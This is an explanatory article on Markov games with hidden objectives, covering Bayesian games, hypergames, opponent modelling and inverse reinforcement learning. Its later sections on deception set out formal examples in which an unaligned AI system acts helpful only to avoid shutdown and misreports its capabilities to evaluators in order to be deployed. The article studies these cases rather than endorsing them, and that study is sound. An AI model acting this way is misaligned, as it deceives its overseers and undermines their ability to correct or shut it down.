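# Modelling opponents with hidden objectives in Markov games and related decision models

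## What a Markov game contains, and what it leaves out

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents acting over time in a shared environment. At each step, every agent picks an action, their combined actions move the environment into a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. Mathematicians and economists usually call it a stochastic game. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) list applications from advertising and pricing to fisheries in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. The model also underlies most work on reinforcement learning (learning to act by trial and error) with more than one learner.

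In a standard Markov game, every agent knows every other agent's objective. Burglars, bidders and network attackers usually don't reveal theirs. Their opponents have to infer the objective from their actions, and the burglar, bidder or attacker chooses those actions knowing this. Research on hidden objectives extends the Markov game to cover such cases.

### The one-agent model

With a single agent, a Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

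A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so the value of following $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right].$$

One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that play continues for another step. Every MDP has at least one best policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the current state, but this stops being true once there is an opponent.

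### Adding a second agent

Shapley (1953) introduced the two-player model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's players had exactly opposed interests, and every step carried some chance of ending the game, which keeps total payoffs finite, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry explains. Littman (1994) brought the model to machine learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, thinking at the time that he was generalising the MDP. He later noted in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that stochastic games date from 1953 and MDPs from 1957, and so described the MDP as a restricted Markov game in which the opponent has only one choice in every state.

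A two-player Markov game is the list $\langle S, A_1, A_2, T, R_1, R_2, \gamma\rangle$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)$ and each player's reward now depend on both players' actions. If $R_2=-R_1$, the game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

In a small example, a building has a vault at its left end and an archive at its right end. An intruder in the yard wants to get into only one particular room. On the first step, the intruder crosses the yard to the left or right door while the guard watches. On the second step, the guard locks one room for the rest of the night and the intruder simultaneously heads for one of the rooms. The intruder can reach the room beside the chosen door in that step but needs one more step to reach the far room. Getting into the wanted room is worth 1 to the intruder and −1 to the guard. Everything else is worth 0 to both.

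The state records where the intruder is and which room, if any, the guard has locked. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the first step counted as $t=0$, an intruder who wants the vault and finds it open gets a return of 0.9 through the left door and $0.9^2=0.81$ through the right, so the detour reduces the return by 0.09.

### What counts as a solution

In an MDP "best policy" has a plain meaning. In a Markov game, how well a policy does depends on who is on the other side. The simplest thing to define is therefore a best response, the policy that earns most against one particular policy of the opponent:

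$$\mathrm{BR}_1(\pi_2)=\arg\max_{\pi_1} V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s).$$

Against a guard who always locks the archive, an intruder after the vault should take the left door and walk in.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. No player $i$ can gain by switching alone to some other policy $\pi_i$:

$$V_i^{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*}(s)\;\ge\;V_i^{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*}(s),$$

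where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the policies of everyone else. Shapley showed that equilibria in policies depending only on the current state exist for two-player zero-sum games, and a later proof by Fink covers any number of players and any rewards. Finding one is another matter. Deng and colleagues proved that even approximating such an equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but for which nobody knows a fast general method.

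Zero-sum games are better behaved. Write $V$ for the intruder's value, $\pi_I$ for its policy and $\pi_G$ for the guard's. The minimax value is

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi_I}\min_{\pi_G}V^{\pi_I,\pi_G}(s)=\min_{\pi_G}\max_{\pi_I}V^{\pi_I,\pi_G}(s).$$

The left-hand expression is the most the intruder can secure whatever the guard does, and the right-hand expression is the least the guard can hold the intruder to. The two are equal by the minimax theorem, which von Neumann first proved in 1928 for games without a changing state, according to the history in *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*. Shapley's result extends the theorem to stochastic games.

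A minimax policy may have to be random. In rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who expects it, and the only safe policy is to play each option with probability one third, which gives a value of 0. Littman's toy soccer game, played on a four-by-five grid, also requires a random policy, because a clever defender can block any predictable attacker forever.

He then used it to compare two ways of learning. He trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, and two with minimax-Q, a variant that plans for the worst opponent. All four won more than 99% of their games against a player who moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies still won 35.0% and 37.5% of those games, while the Q-learning policies won none, so a policy's record against the random player was a poor guide to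 how it would do against a challenger. A fully trained minimax policy should have broken even, so a million steps of training had evidently not been enough. Littman later called the freezing awkward, since an agent that kept learning might have adapted.

### The guard's problem, with and without the target

Suppose the guard knows that the intruder wants the vault. We can solve the game by working backwards. At either door, locking the vault holds the intruder's payoff to 0, while locking the archive lets the intruder into the vault. The guard therefore locks the vault whichever door the intruder reaches. The first step then leads only to states worth 0, so the value of the whole game is 0. If the intruder wants the archive, the guard locks the archive instead, and the value is again 0.

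If the guard doesn't know the intruder's target, there are two candidate reward functions, $R_{\text{vault}}$ and $R_{\text{archive}}$, but the minimax formula needs one. Solving with $R_{\text{vault}}$ gives the policy "always lock the vault", and solving with $R_{\text{archive}}$ gives "always lock the archive". Either policy loses 0.9 against an intruder with the other target. The standard form provides no way to choose between them, so the guard's problem as stated has no solution.

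The guard can still hold either intruder to 0.45 by tossing a coin, and a guard who thinks the vault is four times as likely a target as the archive does better on average by locking the vault. But both answers extend the model. The first adds a rule about worst cases across several games, and the second adds a probability distribution over those games.

How much a player can still compute depends on whose reward is unknown. The guard's game is zero-sum, so the hidden target also determines the guard's own losses. In a game that isn't zero-sum, a player may know its own reward function fully and be ignorant only of its opponent's. It can then still compute the payoff it can guarantee itself, but it can't compute an equilibrium, because it doesn't know which responses are best for the opponent.

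In at least one family of games, not knowing the rewards does little harm. In *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, Ablin and Cohen (2025) studied zero-sum Markov games that are symmetric, which roughly means that the players could swap places without changing the game. They proved that a learner who sees the opponent's actions but no payoffs can compete with a fully informed adversary by copying what it does locally. The guard can't use this method because the guard locks rooms while the opponent breaks into them, so their game isn't symmetric.

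### Hidden states, hidden policies, hidden objectives

An opponent's objective is only one of the things that a player might not know, and the other gaps are easier to live with.

Fog in the yard would hide part of the state. The guard would then keep a belief, a probability distribution over where the intruder might be, and update it from what it could see. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) treats a version in which the players receive only signals about the state, and replaces the original game with a stochastic game whose states are beliefs. This can be very hard to compute, but fog does not hide information strategically, as an opponent might.

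The guard may instead know that the intruder wants the vault but not how it picks a door, in which case the policy is hidden. If the intruder's habits are fixed, the guard can learn them by counting its choices. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the condition precisely: other agents can be treated as part of the environment as long as their behaviour stays fixed, but not when they are learning too. Even if the intruder's habits shift, the guard can still use the minimax policy of locking the vault, which makes those habits irrelevant.

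When the objective is hidden, the guard loses that fallback and has to infer the objective from actions the intruder chose. An intruder who knows that the guard is watching the doors can choose a door to influence what the guard infers. Hidden state can also create this problem, since a poker hand is part of the state and its holder can bluff about it. The problem arises whenever someone with a stake in the outcome both knows the hidden fact and produces the evidence for it, and an agent pursuing a private objective is always in that position.

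*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) builds its model around this problem, with computer security in mind. An attacker who wants money will look for payment details, while one who wants to cause disruption will look for the machine that controls physical equipment. The defender has to protect the network before it knows which of them it is facing.

### Bayes' rule, and who supplies its inputs

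The standard way to learn from actions is Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ be the possible objective and $b(\theta)$ the guard's belief in it before the intruder moves. After seeing action $a$ in state $s$, the guard's new belief is

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi(a\mid s,\theta')\,b(\theta')}.$$

The guard multiplies its old belief in each objective by the probability that an intruder with that objective would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

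Say the guard starts at 50–50. From past break-ins it reckons that intruders after the vault use the left door 90% of the time, and intruders after the archive 30% of the time. Tonight's intruder takes the left door. The belief in "vault" becomes

$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.60}=0.75,$$

and the guard locks the vault. Had the intruder taken the right door, the same sum would have given $0.05/0.40=0.125$, and the guard would have locked the archive.

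The arithmetic is correct if the 90% and the 30% are right. Those numbers come from the intruder's own policy, $\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$, which the intruder can change at any time. Zhang and colleagues note that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy therefore can't compute the updated belief. Watching the yard more carefully won't help, because the guard still won't know how likely each type of intruder is to take the actions it sees.

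### Concealment, deception and manipulation

Everyday speech runs these words together, but they call for different defences.

Concealment is acting so that the observer's belief about one's objective stays uncertain. Suppose all intruders take the left door whatever they are after, and the guard knows this. The two probabilities in Bayes' rule are then equal and cancel, so the guard stays at 50–50 without believing anything false. Intruders who want the archive have a longer walk as a result.

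Deception goes further, because the deceiver acts to give someone a false belief that is useful to the deceiver. Suppose an intruder who wants the vault takes the right door, while the guard still assumes the earlier probabilities of 90% and 30%. The guard's belief that the intruder wants the vault drops to 0.125, so it locks the archive, and the intruder walks the length of the building and collects 0.81. If the intruder had taken the left door, it would have found the vault locked and got nothing. Zhang and colleagues give a real example in Operation Fortitude, the Allied scheme of 1944 to persuade Germany that the main landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais and not in Normandy.

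An agent can also deceive without feinting, by lying about its rewards before play begins. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, give a one-step example, with the victim's payoff first in each cell:

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays U | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Victim plays D | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

When both players know these rewards, the only equilibrium without randomness is D against L, and the attacker gets 0. If the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers R, the victim will reason correctly from this false reward function and play U. The attacker then plays L and gets 5.

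Manipulation is the broadest of the three words. It means changing another agent's beliefs, learning or behaviour for one's own gain, even if no false belief is involved. For example, suppose a guard learns from experience and dislikes noise, and an intruder sets off a loud siren every night that the guard locks the vault. After a few weeks the guard locks the archive instead. The guard correctly believes that locking the vault brings on the siren, but the intruder has still manipulated the guard into leaving the vault open.

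## Adding a hidden objective to the model

In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to treat ignorance of an opponent's objective as ordinary chance, which gives the guard's problem a solution. Most later models of hidden objectives either build on his method or drop one of its assumptions.

### Harsanyi's device

Game theorists distinguish imperfect information from incomplete information. A poker player has imperfect information because she knows the rules and the payoffs but hasn't seen her opponent's cards. The guard has incomplete information because it doesn't know the intruder's objective. Harsanyi turned incomplete information into imperfect information by adding an imaginary player called nature, which deals the intruder a card that reads "vault" or "archive" before play begins. The card is the intruder's type. Only the intruder sees it, but both players know the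 probability of each card. As Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy explain in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), the conversion requires the set of types and their probabilities to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The guard can now compare policies. If $p(\theta)$ is the probability that nature deals type $\theta$, and $R_\theta$ is the pair of reward functions that goes with it, the guard's expected payoff is

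$$\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\,V_G^{\pi_I(\cdot\mid\theta),\,\pi_G}(s_0;R_\theta).$$

Suppose the intruder's objective is the vault with probability 0.8 and the archive otherwise, and every intruder takes the left door. If the guard locks the vault, only intruders seeking the archive get in, after the longer walk, and the expected loss is $0.2\times0.81=0.162$. If the guard locks the archive instead, the expected loss is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$.

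In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the guard's policy maximises this expected payoff, and the intruder's policy is a best response for each card it might hold. The intruder's policy must cover both cards, even though the intruder holds only one, because what the guard infers from a vault intruder's choice of door depends on what an archive intruder would have done. Equilibrium also supplies the missing inputs to Bayes' rule, since the probabilities the guard assigns to each type's actions must match that type's actual policy.

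### Types in a Markov game

Harsanyi's original games had no states and no passage of time. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, combined them with Shapley's stochastic games and called the result a stochastic Bayesian game. They wanted to build agents that can work with unfamiliar agents, such as rescue robots from different makers, so the model doesn't assume that any of them is hostile. For the guard and the intruder, the model has the following parts.

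| Part | In the guard's game |
|---|---|
| States $S$ | The intruder's position and which room, if any, the guard has locked. Play starts in the yard and ends when the intruder is inside a room or shut out |
| Actions $A_I, A_G$ | The intruder picks a door, then heads for a room. The guard watches, then locks a room |
| Transitions $T$ | The movement rules: one step to the near room, two to the far one, no entry to a locked one |
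| Types $\Theta_I, \Theta_G$ | Vault or archive for the intruder; a single type for the guard |
| Type distribution $\Delta$ | One half each, with one draw before the first step |
| Payoffs $u_I, u_G$ | 1 and −1 when the intruder enters the room on its card, otherwise 0 |
| Policies $\pi_I, \pi_G$ | Action probabilities given the history of play and, for the intruder, its card |

One of this version's two departures from the published definition is that it draws the types only once. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy have nature sample them again at every step, which suits people who switch between habits. A burglar seldom changes targets between the yard and the door, so the model must explicitly assume a single draw. The difference matters because the usual form of Bayes' rule can break down when types change. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of an opponent with one type that always plays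 A and another that always plays B, with a coin toss choosing between them at each step. Once both actions have appeared, neither type alone could have produced the history, so both probabilities fall to zero and the update is undefined.

The other departure is in the payoffs, which in the published definition depend on the state, the actions and the player's own type. The guard's losses depend on the intruder's card, so $u_G$ also needs the intruder's type as an input. Yang and Zhu (2025) define a Markov game of this kind in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, where a hidden "mode" $\theta$ affects both sides' rewards and the transitions. The defender knows the mode, which is the deception technique it is running on a computer network, and the attacker keeps a belief about it.

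The policies in the table depend on the history of play, whereas equilibrium policies in a standard Markov game can depend on the current state alone. For example, two intruders may stand in the same corridor after coming through different doors. The guard has reason to treat them differently, because the door each one used is evidence about their card.

### The type as an unseen part of the state

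Albrecht and colleagues point out that one can also fold the type into the state. This gives a partially observable stochastic game, a Markov game in which each player receives its own observations and need not see the whole state. The new state space is $\hat S=S\times\Theta_I$, and the transitions leave the type alone:

$$\hat T\big((s',\theta')\mid(s,\theta),a_I,a_G\big)=\begin{cases}T(s'\mid s,a_I,a_G)&\text{if }\theta'=\theta,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

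The intruder observes $(s,\theta)$ and the guard observes only $s$. The game hasn't changed, but the guard can now use methods designed for hidden states.

These methods apply most directly when the guard knows a fixed policy for each type of intruder. The guard then faces a one-player problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, set out this reduction for an agent that doesn't know which of several policies its opponents are using. Adapted to the guard, their equation for the best achievable value is

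$$V(s,b)=\max_{a_G}\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\sum_{a_I}\pi_I(a_I\mid s,\theta)\Big[u_G+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_I,a_G)\,V(s',b')\Big],$$

where $u_G$ is the guard's immediate payoff and $b'$ is its belief after applying Bayes' rule to the intruder's action. The value now depends on the belief as well as the state. A belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so the guard can't simply list every case.

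Zhu and Lin report that exact solutions are feasible only for tiny problems. Their test problems ranged from about 70 states with two agents to about $4.62\times10^{145}$ states with fifty agents. For the larger ones they used approximations, such as holding the belief fixed while planning, which ignores what the opponents' later actions will reveal. They also assume that opponents' policies depend only on the current state and never adapt. They call this a strong assumption, and it does not hold for an intruder who plans against the guard.

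Once the intruder plans too, it has to consider the guard's belief, because that belief determines which room the guard locks. In this game the intruder can work out the belief, since both players see every move and the guard has no secrets. But if the guard watches the yard through a camera that sometimes fails, the intruder doesn't know whether the guard saw which door it took, so it needs a belief about the guard's belief. To predict the intruder, the guard then needs a belief about that second belief, the intruder needs a belief about the guard's new belief, and so on. Game theorists call this sequence a belief hierarchy.

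Computation also gets harder. Deng and colleagues proved that approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when the players can see everything. Partially observable stochastic games are at least as hard to solve as a special case from decentralised control, in which two agents have separate partial observations but share one reward, and so have no reason to hide anything. Planning for these agents over a limited number of steps is known to be complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The guard's game is much easier because only one side has a secret, and a later section describes how to solve such games.

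### The common prior

Harsanyi's device makes the belief hierarchy manageable. If both players start from one known distribution, each can use the same few numbers to calculate what the other believes, what the other believes about that, and so on. But this relies on a strong assumption about where those numbers come from. According to Albrecht and colleagues, who learned this from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, the early controversy over Bayesian games was about the assumption that players know the true distribution of types in advance.

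In poker, the distribution follows from the deck. For burglaries, police records might provide it. For an opponent nobody has met before, there is no such source, so the guard would have to invent the probabilities, and the intruder would have to know which ones the guard had invented.

Suppose the guard believes the target is the vault with probability 0.8, but the intruder is certain that the guard assigns 0.8 to the archive. Both types of intruder take the left door, so the guard learns nothing from the choice. An intruder targeting the vault expects the guard to lock the archive, which would give the intruder a payoff of 0.9. Both players calculate correctly from their beliefs, but the guard locks the vault and the intruder gets nothing.

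Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, state the condition that this pair of beliefs violates. Let $S$ and $S'$ be complete descriptions of a situation, including what everyone in it believes, and let $P_i^{S}(S')$ be the probability that player $i$ gives to $S'$ when the real situation is $S$. The players' beliefs are consistent with a common prior $p$ only if

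$$p(S')=\sum_{S}P_i^{S}(S')\,p(S)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and situation } S'.$$

Let $S'$ be any situation in which the guard leans towards the vault. The intruder gives $S'$ probability zero, so the right-hand side is zero and $p(S')$ must be zero too. Any prior that satisfies the equation therefore assigns probability zero to the actual situation.

Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook remark that consistent beliefs form a set of "measure zero" among all the beliefs players could hold, which means that beliefs picked at random would almost never be consistent. The remark is better evidence that consistency is a demanding assumption than that it fails in any given case, because real beliefs aren't random. Two people who read the same crime statistics, for example, may well form similar beliefs.

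In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's method, the agent starts with a list of possible opponent types guessed by its designer and its own prior over them. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule and plans the best reply to the resulting mixture of types. It needn't assume that anyone else reasons the same way. If the opponent's type is fixed, is on the list and has positive prior probability, the agent's predictions eventually become accurate, by an extension of a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer. Albrecht and colleagues also found that the choice of prior can affect long-run payoffs. Full planning takes time exponential in the numbers of players, actions and states.

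An agent may predict an opponent accurately and still not identify its type. Albrecht and colleagues describe an opponent that cooperates as long as the agent does. After the agent defects, one type of opponent has a 0.1 probability of switching permanently to defection, and the other type has a 0.5 probability. Both types behave identically after switching, so the agent can predict every later move but will never learn for certain which type it faces.

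### Players who perceive different games

A list of types can omit the opponent's true objective. If the guard has never considered that anyone might want the archive, its belief in "vault" starts at 1 and its belief in "archive" at 0. Bayes' rule will never change these beliefs, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Hypergames can model a player who is unaware of an opponent's hidden objective. A hypergame contains a separate game for each player, describing the situation as that player sees it. These games can differ in who is playing, which actions exist or who wants what. In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the others see a different game, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player does. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reviews 49 studies that use the idea, in fields including cybersecurity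 and robotics.

The running example is a game of rock, paper, scissors between two players, here called Al and Bea. Bea doesn't know that scissors exists. In the game she perceives, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so paper is better than rock whatever Al does. She plays paper every time and expects a draw.

Al's gain depends on what he knows about Bea. If he assumes that she sees the full game, he plays the usual random policy and averages 0, even though she always plays paper. If he knows which part of the game she doesn't see, he plays scissors and wins every round.

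One solution concept in the survey, the hypergame Nash equilibrium, requires a single set of strategies to be a Nash equilibrium in every player's version of the game. No such set exists for Al and Bea, because both players mix three options in the only equilibrium of the full game, but both play paper in the only equilibrium of Bea's game. The modeller has to solve each player's game separately and combine the results to predict what they will do.

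That prediction holds only until Al first plays scissors. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, studied such a moment in a full Markov game. They chose hypergames over Bayesian games because the set of possible intentions or abilities is often not public knowledge. Their players play soccer on a three-by-five grid, and one of them has a secret move that takes it two cells down. That player first follows the equilibrium of the game its opponent perceives, and must decide when to switch to a strategy that can use the secret move.

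An opponent who notices something wrong may not yet know what the hidden move is, and it is unclear how a rational player would act in that state. Shi and colleagues therefore have the deceiver plan without assuming how the opponent will react during that period. They prove that their method guarantees a lower bound on the value of the deception, which they define as the deceiver's payoff minus what it would get if the opponent knew about the move from the start.

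A hypergame can represent a false objective in the same way it represents a missing action. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) describes a defender who places traps and fake targets on a graph. The traps mislead the attacker about where moves lead, and the fake targets about which states are goals.

### Knowing more and deceiving

All of these models can represent a player who knows more than its opponent, but none distinguishes having more information from deceiving. Suppose two intruders both want the vault and both take the right door, one to make the guard lock the archive and the other because the left door is jammed. In both cases the guard sees the same action, forms the same false belief and locks the archive, but only the first intruder has deceived the guard.

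Researchers disagree about whether a definition should separate these two cases. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception functionally, as occurring when a signal systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This definition leaves out intention, which avoids arguments about whether a machine can intend anything. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that such a broad definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse for explaining behaviour. When a language model repeats a common misconception because its training favoured those words, the cause is different from when it chooses a falsehood in order to mislead.

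Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, formalised a functional definition of deception. They represent games as multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows show how these depend on each other and what each agent observes. In one example, a shutdown game, an AI system is aligned with human preferences with probability one half, and only the system knows whether it is. The system chooses whether to help, and then a human chooses whether to shut it down.

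An aligned system gets 1 for helping and −1 for refusing, and an unaligned system gets the reverse. Either kind also gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if the human shuts it down. The human gets 1 for leaving an aligned system on or shutting an unaligned one down, and −1 for the opposite choices. In one equilibrium, both kinds of system always help, and the human shuts down only systems that refuse. An unaligned system then earns $-1+10=9$ by helping, whereas refusing would earn it $1-10=-9$.

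To test for an incentive to deceive, Ward and colleagues compare this equilibrium with other versions of the game:

- If the system naively helped only when aligned, the human would shut it down half the time, so the system's policy influences the human.
- If the human could see the system's type, the system's policy would no longer make any difference, so the influence works entirely through the missing information.
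- A human who could see the type would shut down every unaligned system, whereas the human in the equilibrium shuts down none.

The system therefore has an incentive to deceive. But a human who knows that both types of system help learns nothing from seeing one help, so she forms no false belief. The two types are pooling, meaning that they act alike and their actions don't reveal which type a system is. This conceals the system's type without deceiving her. Ward and colleagues intend the definition to be broad enough to include lies of omission, and argue that a high standard of truthfulness may be desirable where safety is critical. That breadth makes the definition less useful to a defender deciding whether to correct a false belief or gather more evidence.

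Later work by Ward and others adds intention, so that deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the test for intention. An agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its chosen policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

The test distinguishes the two intruders. If the archive were certain to be locked, the first would take the left door and collect 0.9 instead of 0.81, which shows that it went right to get the archive locked. The second would still go right, because its left door is jammed.

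In the shutdown game, whether the system deceives the human now depends on what she expects. Suppose she thinks that only aligned systems help. When an unaligned system helps, she becomes falsely certain that it is aligned. If she were going to leave it on either way, the system would refuse to help and earn $1+10=11$ instead of 9, so it helped in order to stay on. It has intentionally caused a false belief and gained 18 by doing so. If the human instead knows that every system helps, the system has the same intention but causes no false belief, so it does not deceive her.

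The intention test accounts for the deceiver's gain only indirectly, through the agent's preferences. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) explicitly requires that the deceiver expect to benefit from a specific false inference and that the victim act against its own interest as a result. A doctor who gives a patient a placebo and calls it medicine is deceiving under the intention test, because the doctor intentionally causes a false belief, but may not be under *ℵ-IPOMDP*, because the patient may be better off for it.

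### When the deceiver misjudges the observer

In the shutdown game, the system understands its situation correctly. Foxabbott and colleagues extended influence diagrams to agents that misunderstand theirs by attaching a description of every agent's beliefs to each diagram. These beliefs can be about further diagrams, which have their own descriptions of agents' beliefs. The agents can disagree about the structure of the game, including who can see what, and don't need a common prior. Interactive POMDPs, explained in a later section, also nest beliefs but don't let agents disagree about the structure of the game.

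In the example, a human evaluates an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The system reports its capabilities as high or low. The human can see the true level and wants to find out whether the system is honest. She gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. It wrongly believes that she can't see its capabilities and that she is testing whether they are dangerously high.

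Reporting "low" every time always gets the system deployed in the game it imagines, but in the real game the human catches it whenever its capabilities are high. So its average payoff is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, whereas honesty would have earned 1. This behaviour isn't a Nash equilibrium of either game.

The combined model has a Nash equilibrium, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that it is a poor guide to behaviour. The human knows that the imagined game isn't real, so any behaviour in it, even acting at random, counts as a best response for her. The equilibrium doesn't explain why the system, which believes the imagined game is real, should expect her to act at random.

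Their alternative uses a finite hierarchy of beliefs. At the bottom, they assume the system thinks the human expects an honest report. A human who expected that would deploy only systems that report low capabilities, so the system's best response is always to report "low". The real human predicts that report, compares it with what she can see, and deploys only if the two match. Each agent now responds sensibly to what it believes about the other. However, the modeller still has to supply the bottom layer, and a different assumption about what the system thinks the human expects could change everything above it.

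The system reports "low" intending to mislead the human. The attempted deception fails because the human sees the system's capabilities directly and never forms a false belief about them.

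## Inferring an opponent's objective from its actions

To infer an opponent's objective by Bayes' rule, an observer needs the probability that an opponent with each possible objective would take each action. Most methods get these probabilities by assuming that the opponent pursues its objective reasonably well and doesn't change its behaviour because of who is observing it.

### From actions to a response

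The observer starts by listing the candidate objectives and giving each a prior probability. Zhu and Lin, for example, tested planners on a grid where every agent heads for a private destination. Their planners initially treat every empty cell as an equally likely destination for each opponent.

The observer then needs a model of how an opponent with each objective would act. The usual choice is the softmax rule, under which an opponent mostly picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) states the rule in terms of costs. Let $C_g(s,a)$ be the estimated cost of reaching goal $g$ from state $s$ by the best plan that begins with action $a$. Then

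$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\exp(-\beta\,C_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(-\beta\,C_g(s,a'))}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the opponent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the optimal action more reliably. The paper's full version also allows for agents that are wrong about the state, and infers their goals and beliefs together. For example, someone who walks up to a locked door may want what is behind it and not know it is locked.

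Suppose an intruder is crossing a wide yard to reach target A or target B, and each step goes towards one or the other. If A is the goal, the cost of a step towards A is about 1.39 lower than that of a step towards B. If B is the goal, the cost of a step towards A is about 0.85 higher. With $\beta=1$, the softmax rule gives a step towards A a probability of 0.8 if A is the goal and 0.3 if B is.

The observer starts at even odds and updates after every step. One step towards A raises the belief in A to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. After three,

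$$b(A)=\frac{0.8^3\times0.5}{0.8^3\times0.5+0.3^3\times0.5}=\frac{0.512}{0.539}\approx0.95.$$

If the fourth step goes towards B, the belief in A falls back to 0.84.

These results depend on $\beta$, which the observer has to guess. Halving $\beta$ changes the two probabilities to 0.67 and 0.40, and the belief after the same three steps is only 0.83. Doubling $\beta$ changes them to 0.94 and 0.16, and the belief rises above 0.99.

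Finally, the observer chooses the best response to its belief. Suppose the guard can protect only one target. If both are worth the same, the guard should protect A after the first step. If B is worth ten times as much, the guard should still protect B after the second step and switch to A only after the third, because after two steps a 0.12 chance of losing B outweighs a 0.88 chance of losing A.

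For longer games, one of Zhu and Lin's cheaper methods works out the best long-run value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ of each action against each type separately, then picks the action with the highest average value under the current belief:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_\theta(s,a).$$

This method treats the opponent's type as if it were about to become visible, so an agent using it never acts just to learn more about that type.

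An observer can also predict actions without inferring an objective. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that counts how often its opponent has taken each action and adds these counts to initial counts that represent its prior. If the guard starts with one imaginary sighting at each door and then sees seven intruders go left and one go right, it predicts "left" with probability $8/10$. Counting requires no assumption about what the opponent wants, but it is little help in states the guard has rarely seen. A guard who has inferred the objective can work out how an opponent with that objective would act in a new state.

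### Inverse reinforcement learning

Listing candidate objectives is practical when only a few are plausible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches a family of reward functions for ones that explain the behaviour of the observed agent, called the demonstrator.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe how the assumptions about the demonstrator have loosened. Ng and Russell's early method, from 2000, looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. Ratliff and colleagues added some slack for suboptimal behaviour in 2006. Most later work follows the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, which assumes that the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) rises exponentially with its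 value:

$$P(\tau\mid R)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big).$$

This is the softmax rule applied to entire courses of action. It allows for random slips, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes distort the inference. An intruder who doesn't know about a short cut will take the long way round every night, and an observer who assumes softmax behaviour will conclude that the intruder wants something on the long route.

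When there are several agents, the observer has to explain each one's behaviour as a response to the others. According to *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025), the standard approach is to look for an inverse Nash equilibrium, a set of reward functions under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. In practice the observer usually has records of play rather than the policies, so the paper assumes that the records come from some equilibrium and looks for the reward parameters and an equilibrium together.

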